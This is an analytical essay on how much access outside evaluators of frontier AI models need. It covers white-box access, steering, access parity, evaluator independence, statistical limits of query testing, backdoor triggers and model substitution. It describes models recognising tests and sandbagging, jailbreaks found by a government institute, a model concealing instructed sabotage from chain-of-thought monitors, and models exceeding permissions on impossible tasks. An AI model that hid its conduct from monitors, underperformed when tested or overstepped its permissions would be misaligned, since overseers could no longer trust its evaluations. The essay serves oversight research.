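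Their wording on activations is slightly inconsistent. The list of recommendations includes access to activations without conditions, while the body of the paper says evaluators should get it by default where sandbagging or evaluation awareness "can reasonably be suspected or hypothesized", even if the model seldom mentions being tested. If evaluators must always assume awareness, the condition is always met. But a developer could read it narrowly and demand grounds for suspicion that only the activations would provide, so the unconditional version is safer. The minimum also omits gradients, which are central to the attacks that Casper and colleagues describe, so "white-box" in the paper's title covers less than the term did in 2024.

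A further recommendation concerns steering, which means changing a model's activations while it runs. In a simple form, the developer replaces a layer's activations *h* with

h′ = h − αv

Here *v* is a direction in the activations associated with recognising a test, and *α* sets how strongly to suppress it. A developer can estimate *v* by comparing the model's average activations on prompts that look like tests with those on prompts that look like real use. A steerable endpoint lets outsiders query the model with this adjustment switched on, without needing to see *v*. Anthropic used this kind of steering on Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and some forms of misbehaviour became more common. Apollo Research and AVERI want outside evaluators to have an equivalent capability wherever a company has built one for its own tests.

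Apollo Research would benefit from better access because it carries out such evaluations for frontier companies. That interest doesn't make the reasoning wrong, and a company that steers its own models in safety tests has already accepted much of it.

### Access parity

The recommendation on steering is one application of access parity. Under this general rule, as Apollo Research and AVERI state it, a company whose internal evaluations relied on a particular kind of access should give its outside evaluators functionally equivalent access, unless it demonstrates that the access is unnecessary or that an alternative would serve equally well. Evaluators therefore don't have to prove in advance that they will find something.

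Tiered access depends on an estimate of how risky a model is, whereas parity gives outside evaluators the same access as insiders. Suppose a company calls its new model a minor update, but its own safety team spends a month studying the activations. Under tiers, outside evaluators might only be able to query the model, while under parity they would get the activations too. Records of who had which permissions are also easier to check than a forecast of harm. When the company invents a better test, parity improves outsiders' access without anyone having to rewrite the tiers.

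Under parity alone, evaluators inherit the company's blind spots. A developer that never examines activations would not have to give outsiders access to them, and one that wanted to shut outsiders out could label its most revealing work research instead of evaluation. That is a good reason to combine parity with a fixed minimum, as Apollo Research and AVERI do.

The effect of parity also depends on which insiders outside evaluators are compared with. Staff who carry out risk assessments are the natural choice, but a company may keep that team small and poorly equipped. Senior alignment researchers probably have wider access, including to models still in training, so parity with them would give evaluators more. A cruder version ignores job titles and requires that if at least ten people at a company can use a model, at least one person at an outside evaluator can too. This would be simple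 to enforce and would cover models that the company never plans to release. But it would miss a dangerous model confined to a team of eight, and it would not guarantee that the evaluator could study a model's internals.

The forum post *Model access for third-parties* compares outsiders' access with that of employees in general. It mainly warns that safety researchers outside the companies will fall behind if they can't use the best models for their own work. The post predicts that public models will lag three to six months behind the best internal ones, and lists high prices, rate limits and refusals as further causes of a gap. A commenter replied that people who study models need different things, such as fine-tuning, access to internals and the ability to write the beginning of the model's answer. A company could therefore give outsiders parity with employees in one of these respects but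 not the other.

"Employee-like access", the phrase frontier companies adopted in September 2026, is equally vague about the comparison, since a salesperson and the head of alignment are both employees. Anthropic has the more demanding aim of closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. OpenAI's approach is closer to minimal sufficient access than to parity, as it gives outside assessors some of the resources its researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes this but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

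### Cost, scarce evaluators and modest models

A rule covering every frontier model would require many more deep evaluations, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes evaluations as costly and technically complex. Supporters can reply that companies already bear part of the cost, since under parity evaluators would use tools that exist for insiders. One commenter on *Model access for third-parties* expects companies to build secure interfaces for fine-tuning anyway, because they will want to rely less on trust in their own staff, and extending these interfaces to outsiders would then be relatively cheap. This is plausible for the technology, but it would not reduce the hours that engineers spend answering evaluators' questions, which grow with every model.

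The shortage of qualified people is harder to deal with. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites surveys that found auditors lack shared standards, tools and protections, and that the work is concentrated in well-resourced places. In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI, or two person-years. Twenty such assessments a year would occupy roughly 40 specialists full-time. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter calls for several organisations inside each company, covering different risks, which would raise the number further.

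Casper and colleagues attribute the shortage of evaluators partly to shallow access, since outsiders can't improve white-box methods on models they can't access. Waiting for a mature profession before granting access could therefore mean waiting indefinitely. Apollo Research likewise urged companies in 2024 to start building the necessary arrangements early. But these arguments support starting now more than they support covering every model now. As long as evaluators are scarce, someone has to choose which models they examine first. Risk is the obvious basis for that choice, so the sliding scale may return as the order in which models are evaluated.

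Critics can also object that deep access to a modest model creates a needless risk of leaks. A company's small update may count as frontier because it performs close to the best models, yet evaluators may learn almost nothing new from it. Supporters can reply that a leak of a modest model would do less harm. GovAI argues that evaluators who work inside a company can have deeper access under stronger security controls, and Hurel and colleagues, who rate the security risks of deep access as high, still recommend that such concerns not impede safety-critical evaluation. Few extra people would gain access, too. If six evaluators join 1,000 employees who can already reach a model's internals, expected leaks rise by 0.6%, assuming everyone is equally likely to cause one. Evaluators may be more likely to cause a leak, however, because an evaluator known to hold special access becomes a target for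 hackers and may have weaker defences than the developer.

The remaining answer from proponents of deep access to every frontier model is that a model may be more capable than it appears. If it can recognise a test and deliberately underperform, a low score is weak evidence that it needs little scrutiny, and evaluators would need deeper access to find out whether it is underperforming.

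## The case for limited access, and the case that depth is the wrong measure

Nobody can prove in advance that a model isn't hiding something, so the suspicion that it is could justify almost any request for access. Developers generally prefer to start from a specific question and give outsiders the access they need to answer it. Other sceptics don't object to deep access but expect little from it as long as evaluators lack time, independence, sound methods or any power to act on what they find.

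### Why developers want to set the scope

The leading developers support outside testing as an addition to their own. OpenAI says that independent testing alongside its internal work helps guard against "self-confirmation", and it sets confidentiality and publication terms for its testers. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes a process in which a company's own teams assess first what a model can do and then its safeguards. Outsiders can complement either stage "where appropriate", for instance by confirming a result or supplying expertise. Assessors in this role check particular claims and are not free to investigate more widely.

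The best argument for granting only the access a question requires is that much of what a company could reveal would not help answer it. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a safety filter stops requests for help with a biological weapon. The evaluator needs to send many requests, see the filter's verdict on each, and switch the filter off for comparison. The training code would add little, yet it could reveal methods that the company spent years developing. A developer that ties each permission to a question withholds little useful evidence, while protecting its trade secrets, lowering the risk of leaks, limiting its legal exposure and saving its engineers' time.

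The worry about trade secrets is reasonable because evaluators often have ties to several rival companies. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) notes that Goodfire took investment from Anthropic in April 2025. OpenAI announced Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026. It isn't clear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, but OpenAI has reason to be careful about what such an assessor sees. The worry mostly concerns training code, data and business plans. Activations reveal something about a model's architecture but not how it was trained, so trade secrets are a fairly weak reason to refuse access that is limited to white-box access.

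Legal exposure is a worse reason to limit access. If an evaluator documents a dangerous flaw in a model, someone suing the company may later use the document to show that the company knew about it. So the company's lawyers will prefer narrow questions. But the public benefits when a company is liable for dangers it knows about, because the company then has more reason to fix them, even though the same liability also gives it a reason not to look for them.

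The staff time required does count against deep access itself. Someone has to explain unfamiliar code, keep the interface running and help trace odd results. If three engineers spend half their time supporting evaluators for 20 business days, the company loses 30 person-days, perhaps just before a release, when the same engineers may be fixing safety problems. Reusable tools would reduce this work but not eliminate it.

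The argument from relevance supports a narrow scope better than shallow access. In early 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. The work covered only part of what the company does, but it dealt with internal systems that no customer can query.

A bigger weakness is that the developer usually chooses the questions. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that AI safety claims still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies or by vendors they select. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, similarly criticizes the White House's accord with AI companies for letting them define the scope and scale of their own oversight. A company could honestly answer every question it commissioned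 without ever commissioning one about the model its own engineers use. If a regulator or the evaluators chose the questions, the developer could still propose the least access that would answer them, which would preserve most of what is sound in the developers' case.

### Access and evidence

The second group of sceptics point out that seeing more doesn't always mean knowing more. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (September 2026), published after key companies had committed to letting outside evaluators into their operations, asks how to ensure that the results are useful. Access is permission to look at something, but an observation is evidence for a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when the claim is false.

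Suppose evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a model is deceptive. They have access to its activations and a probe that flags 60% of deceptive models and 5% of honest ones. If the probe flags nothing, the chance that the model is deceptive falls to about 4.5%:

(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 0.045

If the probe flags deceptive and honest models equally often, the chance stays at 10%, even though the evaluators had the same access. In practice, evaluators will seldom know the 60% figure, because nobody has a large collection of naturally deceptive models to measure it on.

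Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests asking what any safety evaluation measured and what claims that supports. One of her examples is a biology paper reporting that a treatment suppresses the production of a protein, on the evidence that treated cells contain less of it. But the cells might be making the protein as fast as before and breaking it down faster. Similarly, a probe may show that a model's activations differ between two sets of prompts without showing that the model represents one set as a test.

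OpenAI gives similar advice. Its *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, also from OpenAI, says assessments increasingly need to disclose which system the evaluators tested, its tools and test software, how they tried to bring out its abilities, what resources they had and how they checked the results. These details can matter more than the tier of access. An agent that fails a hacking task when its test software allows 20 steps might succeed with 200, and an evaluator who studied its activations during the short run could easily miss this.

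Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about "verifying" and "auditing" before the science of loss of control can support it. Companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control, and good scores on alignment benchmarks may only mean that training taught the model to game them. A financial auditor can compare a company's accounts with an accounting standard, but an AI auditor has no comparable standard for a statement such as "this model is unlikely to seek power", even with every permission a developer can grant.

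Cotra's objection is a good reason to expect less certainty from deep access, but it doesn't show that shallow access would do as well. The uninformative probe in the example might become informative after more research, which requires access to activations. Queries are also still vulnerable to evaluation awareness, the reason Apollo Research (2026) gives for wanting white-box access. The objection is strongest as an argument against using the depth of an audit to measure how much to trust its conclusion.

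Deep methods could also lose their value through use. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* argues that the same competitive pressures shape AI models and the measurements used to check them, so a model can excel at tests without becoming safer. If a model had to pass a standard probe before release, the company would have an incentive to train it until it passed. Evaluators would then need methods that the developer hadn't seen, which is difficult if they work through the developer's interface.

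### What a week is enough for

Too little time can waste even the best access. The gap between the 20 business days in the EU's code and the week that Claude Sonnet 4.5's outside evaluators had is larger than it looks, because evaluators need time to set up. If setup takes three days, a five-day window leaves two days for experiments and a 20-day window leaves 17, so a window four times as long gives them 8.5 times as much useful time. Short windows are particularly bad for white-box work, which probably takes longer to set up than queries because the evaluators' software has to fit the model's architecture and the developer's interface.

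A week of white-box access could still produce results if the evaluators arrive with their prompts and software ready. Collecting activations for a few thousand prompts may take hours, and training a simple probe on them may take minutes. The team could check whether the probe predicts when the model recognises a test, then suppress the corresponding direction in the activations and see whether behaviour changes. It could also use gradients to search for inputs that get past a few refusals, and try a short fine-tuning run. Any attack that succeeded would be a valid finding despite the short time.

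A week is much less adequate for explaining a result or for trusting a negative one. A probe that separates benchmark questions from ordinary users' messages may only have learned to recognise multiple-choice formatting. To rule this out, the evaluators have to write tests that look like ordinary messages, and ordinary messages that look like tests, and then repeat the experiment. Reading 500 transcripts at ten minutes each takes 83 hours, or more than ten of the 15 person-days that a team of three has in a week. AI tools can do much of the reading, but someone has to check their work. The team would also struggle to find good settings for fine-tuning, follow up a surprising result, or retest the model after the developer has fixed something.

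Evaluators' time and access varied widely in 2026. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* argues that Apollo Research, METR and the US government's testing centre lack the time and model access to test rigorously. Some engagements are longer. METR spent three weeks at Anthropic, and Apollo Research planned to spend four months inside OpenAI, but these are not the usual check on a new model before its release.

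Evaluators of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were limited by which version they could test. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute could not properly run tests "to verify the effectiveness of the final configuration". OpenAI said its own external attack campaigns had confirmed that this configuration blocked all verified high-severity jailbreaks (inputs that defeat a model's safeguards) for cyberattacks. A year earlier, in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI had reported giving outside assessors of its o3 model both early versions and the final launch candidates. The two cases aren't quite comparable, because a company can change its safeguards without changing the model. Still, even with white-box access to an earlier version of GPT-5.5, the institute could not have determined whether a later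 fix worked.

Some evidence doesn't exist until a system is released. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that short-term testing reveals little about how a system performs in the real world, who gains or loses from it, or what its later effects are. They want ongoing evaluation grounded in law. A hospital's records of which patients its triage system misclassified could be more useful than another month of access to the model's gradients.

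Developers and governments can fix most of these problems by starting earlier, allowing more days and letting evaluators return. But when the testing period can't be extended, deeper access may be the wrong choice. A team with five days and no software ready for the model would probably learn more by querying it.

### Independence and editorial control

An evaluator who has enough time may still not be free to report what the evidence shows. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations, has tried to set minimum terms for evaluations. According to Transluce's *Governance*, Transluce founded and chairs the forum, which published the AEF-1 standard and a checklist in December 2025. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists METR, RAND and a Princeton University group among the forum's founding members and notes that the European AI Office endorsed key provisions of the standard.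 AEF-1 bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator organisationally or financially, and requires evaluators to disclose possible conflicts of interest.

The forum's open letter of September 2026 sets five conditions for embedding evaluators, and only the last concerns depth of access. AI Evaluator Forum wants companies to

- rely on evaluators that they do not own or govern, that have no other significant business with them and that keep full editorial control;
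- embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where their conclusions differ;
- allow evaluators to speak directly to the board and to publish their methods, findings and evidence, after a time-limited redaction process for narrow reasons such as security and privacy;
- protect evaluators from retaliation for unflattering conclusions, including lawsuits and loss of funding;
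- give them access equivalent to that of senior staff who carry out comparable risk assessments, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

The signatories therefore don't treat independence as a substitute for depth of access. They also describe embedded evaluation as complementing greater public transparency and broader access for independent researchers.

A developer's control over what evaluators publish matters more as access gets deeper. Suppose one evaluator studies a model's activations for a month under a contract that lets the developer delete findings, while another only queries the model but can publish everything. The public may learn more from the second evaluator, even if the first knows far more. The first evaluator's report would also sound more authoritative, which makes missing findings more harmful. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting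 Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. Outsiders often can't tell whether a contract lets the developer remove findings. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, which applies AEF-1 to twelve evaluation projects, had to judge their access and independence from observable signs because the contract terms were not public.

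AEF-1 also leaves gaps. Its checklist question covers only evaluation staff who "simultaneously" work for the company or its direct competitors. Bak-Coleman points out that this misses people who have just left the company or have a job offer from it. In a METR assessment of Anthropic in November 2026, the answer to this question was "No", even though one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

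An evaluator's hope of being invited back is the hardest conflict of interest to remove, and deeper access makes it worse. Anyone can buy ordinary access to a public model, so a critic loses little if the company withdraws it. Only the company can grant access to activations or internal records, so an evaluator whose work depends on them has much more to lose from an unwelcome report. The forum's letter lists lawsuits and funding as forms of pressure but doesn't specifically mention the loss of future access. Contracts for several years, or a legal right to access, would reduce this pressure. Without them, deeper access could produce better evidence but also make the evaluator more cautious.

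An evaluator can also be independent of the developer and still depend on others. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that many of the forum's members share staff and funders with the AI industry and with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has heavily funded AI safety. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked for their closeness to the movement. Government evaluators face different pressures. *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026) reports that officials at the US Commerce Department's AI centre, nominally an independent division, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Shared funders don't make a particular finding false, and others can check a finding by reproducing it. But only a few organisations can reproduce a result that depends on a model's internals, so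 the public has to rely more on the evaluator's character. Giving several evaluators with different funders the same deep access would help.

### Who has to act on a warning

Even a trustworthy warning does no good if no one acts on it. Torchbearer Community, summarising an argument by its co-founder Gabriel Alfour, objects that no meaningful regulation yet stops or restricts a model based on evaluation results, and that companies control evaluators' access, timing and confidentiality terms.

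The earlier calculation of when deeper access is worth its cost assumed that someone acts on what evaluators find. Without that assumption, the condition becomes

p × d × r × q × H > C

where *r* is the probability that evaluators report a danger they have found and *q* is the probability that the company or a regulator then prevents the harm. In the earlier example, deeper access was worth an extra $500,000 if a miss would cause more than $500 million of harm. If evaluators always report but the company acts only one time in five, the harm has to exceed $2.5 billion. Raising *q* from 20% to 100% would multiply the value of the evaluation by five, as much as raising *d*, the gain in detection from deeper access, from 10 to 50 percentage points.

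The sceptics are right that depth can be the wrong thing to improve first. When queries already reveal the danger, money is better spent on making someone respond to it. But the factors multiply, so an evaluator with full independence and legal backing achieves nothing extra if *d* is zero. When queries can't reveal the danger, no amount of authority makes up for the missing evidence.

How likely a company is to act also depends on what the evaluators find. OpenAI credits tests by the American and British government institutes with concrete improvements to its systems, so voluntary arrangements can have some effect. A hole in a filter is relatively easy to fix, and fixing it lets the release go ahead. If the evaluators find that the company should not release its best model at all, it would lose far more by complying, and evaluators who have no authority cannot force it to.

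## What testing through an API finds and misses

Evaluators have found serious problems in frontier models just by sending inputs and reading the outputs. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, including those in which the model acted as an agent over many steps. The institute also found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch of GPT-5.6, according to the security vendor Penligent, which cites OpenAI's system card (the safety document that accompanies a release). OpenAI reproduced and blocked those attacks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

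Queries can also reveal dangerous capabilities if evaluators give the model tools and a task. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an expert-led test in which the model found unknown vulnerabilities and combined them into an attack that escaped a browser's sandbox, the barrier meant to isolate the browser from the rest of the computer. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records that success rates on its self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Evaluators don't need to know how a model completed a task to be sure that it can. The main doubt is whether the test was realistic. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* notes that the institute's simulated networks don't yet include active defenders, so a model that breaks into one might still fail against a well-guarded company.

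The AI Security Institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, so a pass-or-fail verdict on safeguards is not very informative. Measuring the effort an attack takes is more useful. For some kinds of request, the institute found a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart. Repeated attempts also raise an attacker's odds. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

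### What each addition reveals

The additions Charnock and colleagues include in black-box access help evaluators tell whether a model refused, a filter intervened, or the model lacked the ability.

Switching off the safety classifiers lets evaluators test the model by itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports jailbreak tests run this way and warns that they measure only one layer of the company's defences. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on one set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose a filter catches 99% of harmful answers. If it fails independently of the model, only 0.085% of the attacks succeed. But a disguise that gets a request past the model may also get the answer past the filter. If the filter catches only half of the harmful answers Astra gives to these attacks, 4.25% succeed, 50 times as many. Evaluators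 therefore have to test the layers together as well as separately.

A helpful-only model shows what a model could do for someone who got past its refusals. Anthropic used one to test whether Mythos 5.1 could run influence campaigns. Such tests matter because safeguards can hide a large danger. For example, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers with chemical or biological weapons. Evaluators can also use a helpful-only model to write attacks. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used a helpful-only version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write 100,000 queries for each test, designed to extract instructions for making dangerous substances. But a high score from a helpful-only model doesn't show that the released version is easy to jailbreak, and a low score may only mean that the evaluators prompted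 it badly.

Checkpoints, the snapshots of a model from earlier in training, let evaluators see when an ability or tendency appeared. If a model's score on a hacking test climbs for months and then drops just before release, late training may have removed the ability or taught the model to refuse or underperform. Evaluators can't tell which of these happened from the scores alone, but they can see which part of training to investigate. They can also debug their tests on early checkpoints before the final model is ready.

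The raw chain of thought can reveal why a model did something. To measure how much it helps, OpenAI had a second model, the monitor, answer questions about Astra's behaviour, such as whether a hint had influenced Astra's answer. Monitors that could read Astra's reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only its actions and final outputs.

But this advantage is shrinking. Astra's reasoning revealed less than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most lengths, mostly because Astra wrote less of it and sometimes wrote almost nothing. Astra is also much better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI gave models instructions about their reasoning, such as to avoid certain words or use only lowercase letters. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. When OpenAI told Astra to carry out sabotage and hide it, monitors that saw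 its actions did better than those that read only its reasoning. A highly sensitive monitor with the full record missed almost nothing, although Astra sometimes avoided triggering the most urgent alert in OpenAI's production system. Evaluators therefore need the record of actions as well as the reasoning. OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques that go beyond reading the chain of thought, which supports the case for deeper access.

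### What a clean result is worth

Queries are much worse at showing that a model is safe. Suppose a model fails on a fraction *p* of prompts, and evaluators send *n* independent prompts without seeing a failure. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with it at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

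The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 10,000 clean queries, the failure rate could still be 0.03%. At that rate, a model that people use 100 million times a day would fail 30,000 times a day.

| Clean independent queries | Failure rate could still be | Failures a day at 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 300 |
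| 300,000,000 | 0.000001% | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be zero. But evaluators can rarely afford the tests in the lower rows of the table. At one cent per query, 300 million queries would cost $3 million, and every answer would also need grading. Jones and colleagues put typical test sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

The same arithmetic applies to developers' own results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what they had permission to do. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra 0% of the time. This is a large improvement, but if the test had 100 independent trials, a 0% result would be compatible with a true rate of up to 3%. OpenAI later added to the system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't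 establish reliability across settings.

The formula also requires independent trials, but test prompts often resemble one another. Suppose 10,000 prompts consist of 100 basic requests with 100 rewordings each, and results within each group of rewordings have a correlation of 0.1. The standard correction for grouped samples divides 10,000 by 1 + 99 × 0.1, or 10.9. The test is then equivalent to about 917 independent prompts, and the limit rises from 30,000 failures a day to about 330,000.

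Asking each question only once can also miss harmful answers, because a model's answers vary. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open models without any jailbreak. When they took each model's most predictable answer, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. These rates are weak evidence about today's frontier models, and they are very sensitive to the automated judge. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag about 63% of requests after 10,000 samples, even if every answer were harmless. Still, repeated sampling can change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tied on single answers,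 but Qwen answered fewer requests harmfully after 10,000 samples.

Even a large and varied test supports a conclusion about deployment only under two assumptions. The first is that the test inputs resemble real use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* describes a good way to approximate real use. Before release, OpenAI took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply to each. These conversations are more realistic than invented questions, but people may use a more capable model for new purposes, and attackers change their methods. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewordings of a request can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so small differences between test inputs and real ones can matter a great deal.

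The second assumption is that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, which evaluation awareness puts in doubt.

### Reading probabilities instead of counting answers

Log-probabilities let evaluators measure rare answers without waiting for them to appear. If a harmful answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000, evaluators need about 10,000 samples to see it once on average, and about a million to estimate its probability to within roughly 10%. With log-probabilities, they can supply the answer themselves and have the model score it. The probability of the whole answer *y* to a prompt *x* is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

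P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

If an answer has four tokens with probabilities of 10%, 20%, 10% and 5%, its total probability is 1 in 10,000. The model can compute this in a single pass.

The gain is smaller for open-ended harm, because a model can give the same dangerous instructions in many different ways. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the probability of one fixed answer may not reflect how likely the model is to give useful instructions. In reasoning models, the probability of an answer also depends on the chain of thought before it, so evaluators would still need some sampling to average over many chains.

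Jones and colleagues also used these probabilities to forecast risks at a much larger scale than they tested. For each query, they measured the probability *p* of the bad behaviour and calculated a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They fitted this line to the ten highest test scores and extended it to larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk. This accuracy is useful for deciding whether a model needs more work, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for a catastrophic risk. The forecasts also depend on test and deployment queries coming from the same distribution.

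Angell and colleagues handle open-ended answers with importance sampling. They draw answers from an altered, less safe version of the model, which produces harmful ones more often, and then correct for the alteration:

estimated risk = (1/k) Σᵢ [p(yᵢ | x) / q(yᵢ | x)] × h(yᵢ)

Here *k* is the number of samples, *p* is the probability of an answer under the original model, *q* is its probability under the altered one, and *h* is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose 200 of 500 answers are harmful and the ratio *p*/*q* for those answers averages 1/4,000. The estimated risk is then 0.4 × 1/4,000, or 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues needed a tenth to a twentieth as many samples as ordinary sampling to get matching estimates.

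They made the altered model by steering its activations, which requires more than grey-box access, but they mention prompting and fine-tuning as other ways to make one. A helpful-only model might therefore work if the developer gave evaluators the log-probabilities of its answers under both that model and the released one. The two models would have to be fairly similar, or a few answers with very large probability ratios would dominate the estimate. This makes log-probabilities a relatively easy step up from black-box access, although they can also reveal details of a model's architecture. Ordinary customers can't count on getting them. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) recorded that in March 2025 OpenAI's API returned them for the 20 most likely tokens at each step and Anthropic's returned none.

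### Triggers that sampling won't hit

Drawing more samples or reading log-probabilities helps little if the dangerous behaviour depends on an input the evaluators never try. Suppose a model writes insecure code whenever a prompt contains a phrase that appears in one prompt in ten million. A test of 10,000 realistic prompts has about a 0.1% chance of including the phrase. At 100 million uses a day, users would trigger the behaviour about ten times a day, and an attacker who knew the phrase could trigger it at will.

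A model that misbehaves only when a prompt contains a trigger may produce normal probabilities on all other prompts. Forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues don't solve this problem either, because a line fitted to ordinary prompts doesn't predict a separate behaviour that only a trigger produces. A trigger can also arise without anyone planting it. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that training reduces a model's average error, which can leave it prone to very bad outputs on a small set of rare inputs.

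Evaluators can search for triggers instead of sampling prompts at random, for example by trying variations on prompts that produce odd answers. This works best when prompts close to the trigger also change the output a little. If a backdoor activates only on an exact phrase, similar phrases cause no such change.

### Whether the tested model is the deployed one

A thorough evaluation that finds nothing wrong with a model benefits the public only if the company releases the same system that was tested. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) calls a safety claim "unbound" if nobody can later recover which configuration it was about. A configuration includes the weights, system prompts, filters, settings and serving software, and developers often change these without changing the model's name. In April 2025, for instance, an update made OpenAI's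 GPT-4o unusually sycophantic. OpenAI reversed the change within four days, but the model's name stayed the same, so researchers who had tested it days earlier couldn't tell whether their results still applied.

Version labels don't let an outside tester confirm that a model has stayed the same. Between March and May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 responses from six OpenAI model names, using the same prompt and settings each time. They recorded the "system fingerprint", a code that OpenAI provided to identify the configuration behind a response. Even the most stable name, a dated snapshot of GPT-4o, returned 37 different codes, and its most common code appeared in only 18.8% of responses. A new code may only reflect different hardware, so these results don't show that the model's behaviour changed, but they do show that an outsider can't use the code to confirm that it stayed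 the same.

Developers also apply results from one configuration to another. OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro, which runs the same underlying model with more computation per answer. It tests Pro separately where it thinks the difference could matter. That is reasonable when the difference is small, but outsiders have to trust the company's judgement about when it is.

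Researchers have mostly studied a commercial version of the problem, in which a company sells access to one model and secretly serves a cheaper one. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites Gao and colleagues, who found that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave outputs that didn't statistically match the original weights. Some of these services may have compressed the model to save money. Cai and colleagues' classifiers did no better than chance at telling compressed models from the originals by their text, and asking a model for its name revealed at most its family. Log-probabilities gave stronger evidence where they were available.

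Later methods are better at detecting when a service substitutes another model for the one it advertises. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests a model with questions about obscure numerical facts at the edge of its knowledge, where it repeats the same answer, right or wrong, but other models often give a different one. In tests on 16 commercial models, this caught all 155 substitutions that would have made economic sense, with no false alarms in 16 checks. One audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67, excluding the cost of preparing the questions. Of 28 real services checked, seven didn't match the model they advertised.

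A provider that replaces only some of the answers is harder to catch. *API-TAIL* (2026) scores how surprising each answer would be if it came from the claimed model, adjusts for ordinary differences in settings, and counts the answers that still look out of place. With 200 requests, it had at least a 69% chance of detecting a 10% substitution in 13 of 16 test settings. Two earlier methods, adapted for the comparison, detected nothing in the main tests. But with ordinary user settings, *API-TAIL* never detected a 10% substitution by the previous version of Qwen served from the developer's own platform, even with 400 requests. The auditor also needs the claimed model's weights, which most evaluators of closed models don't have.

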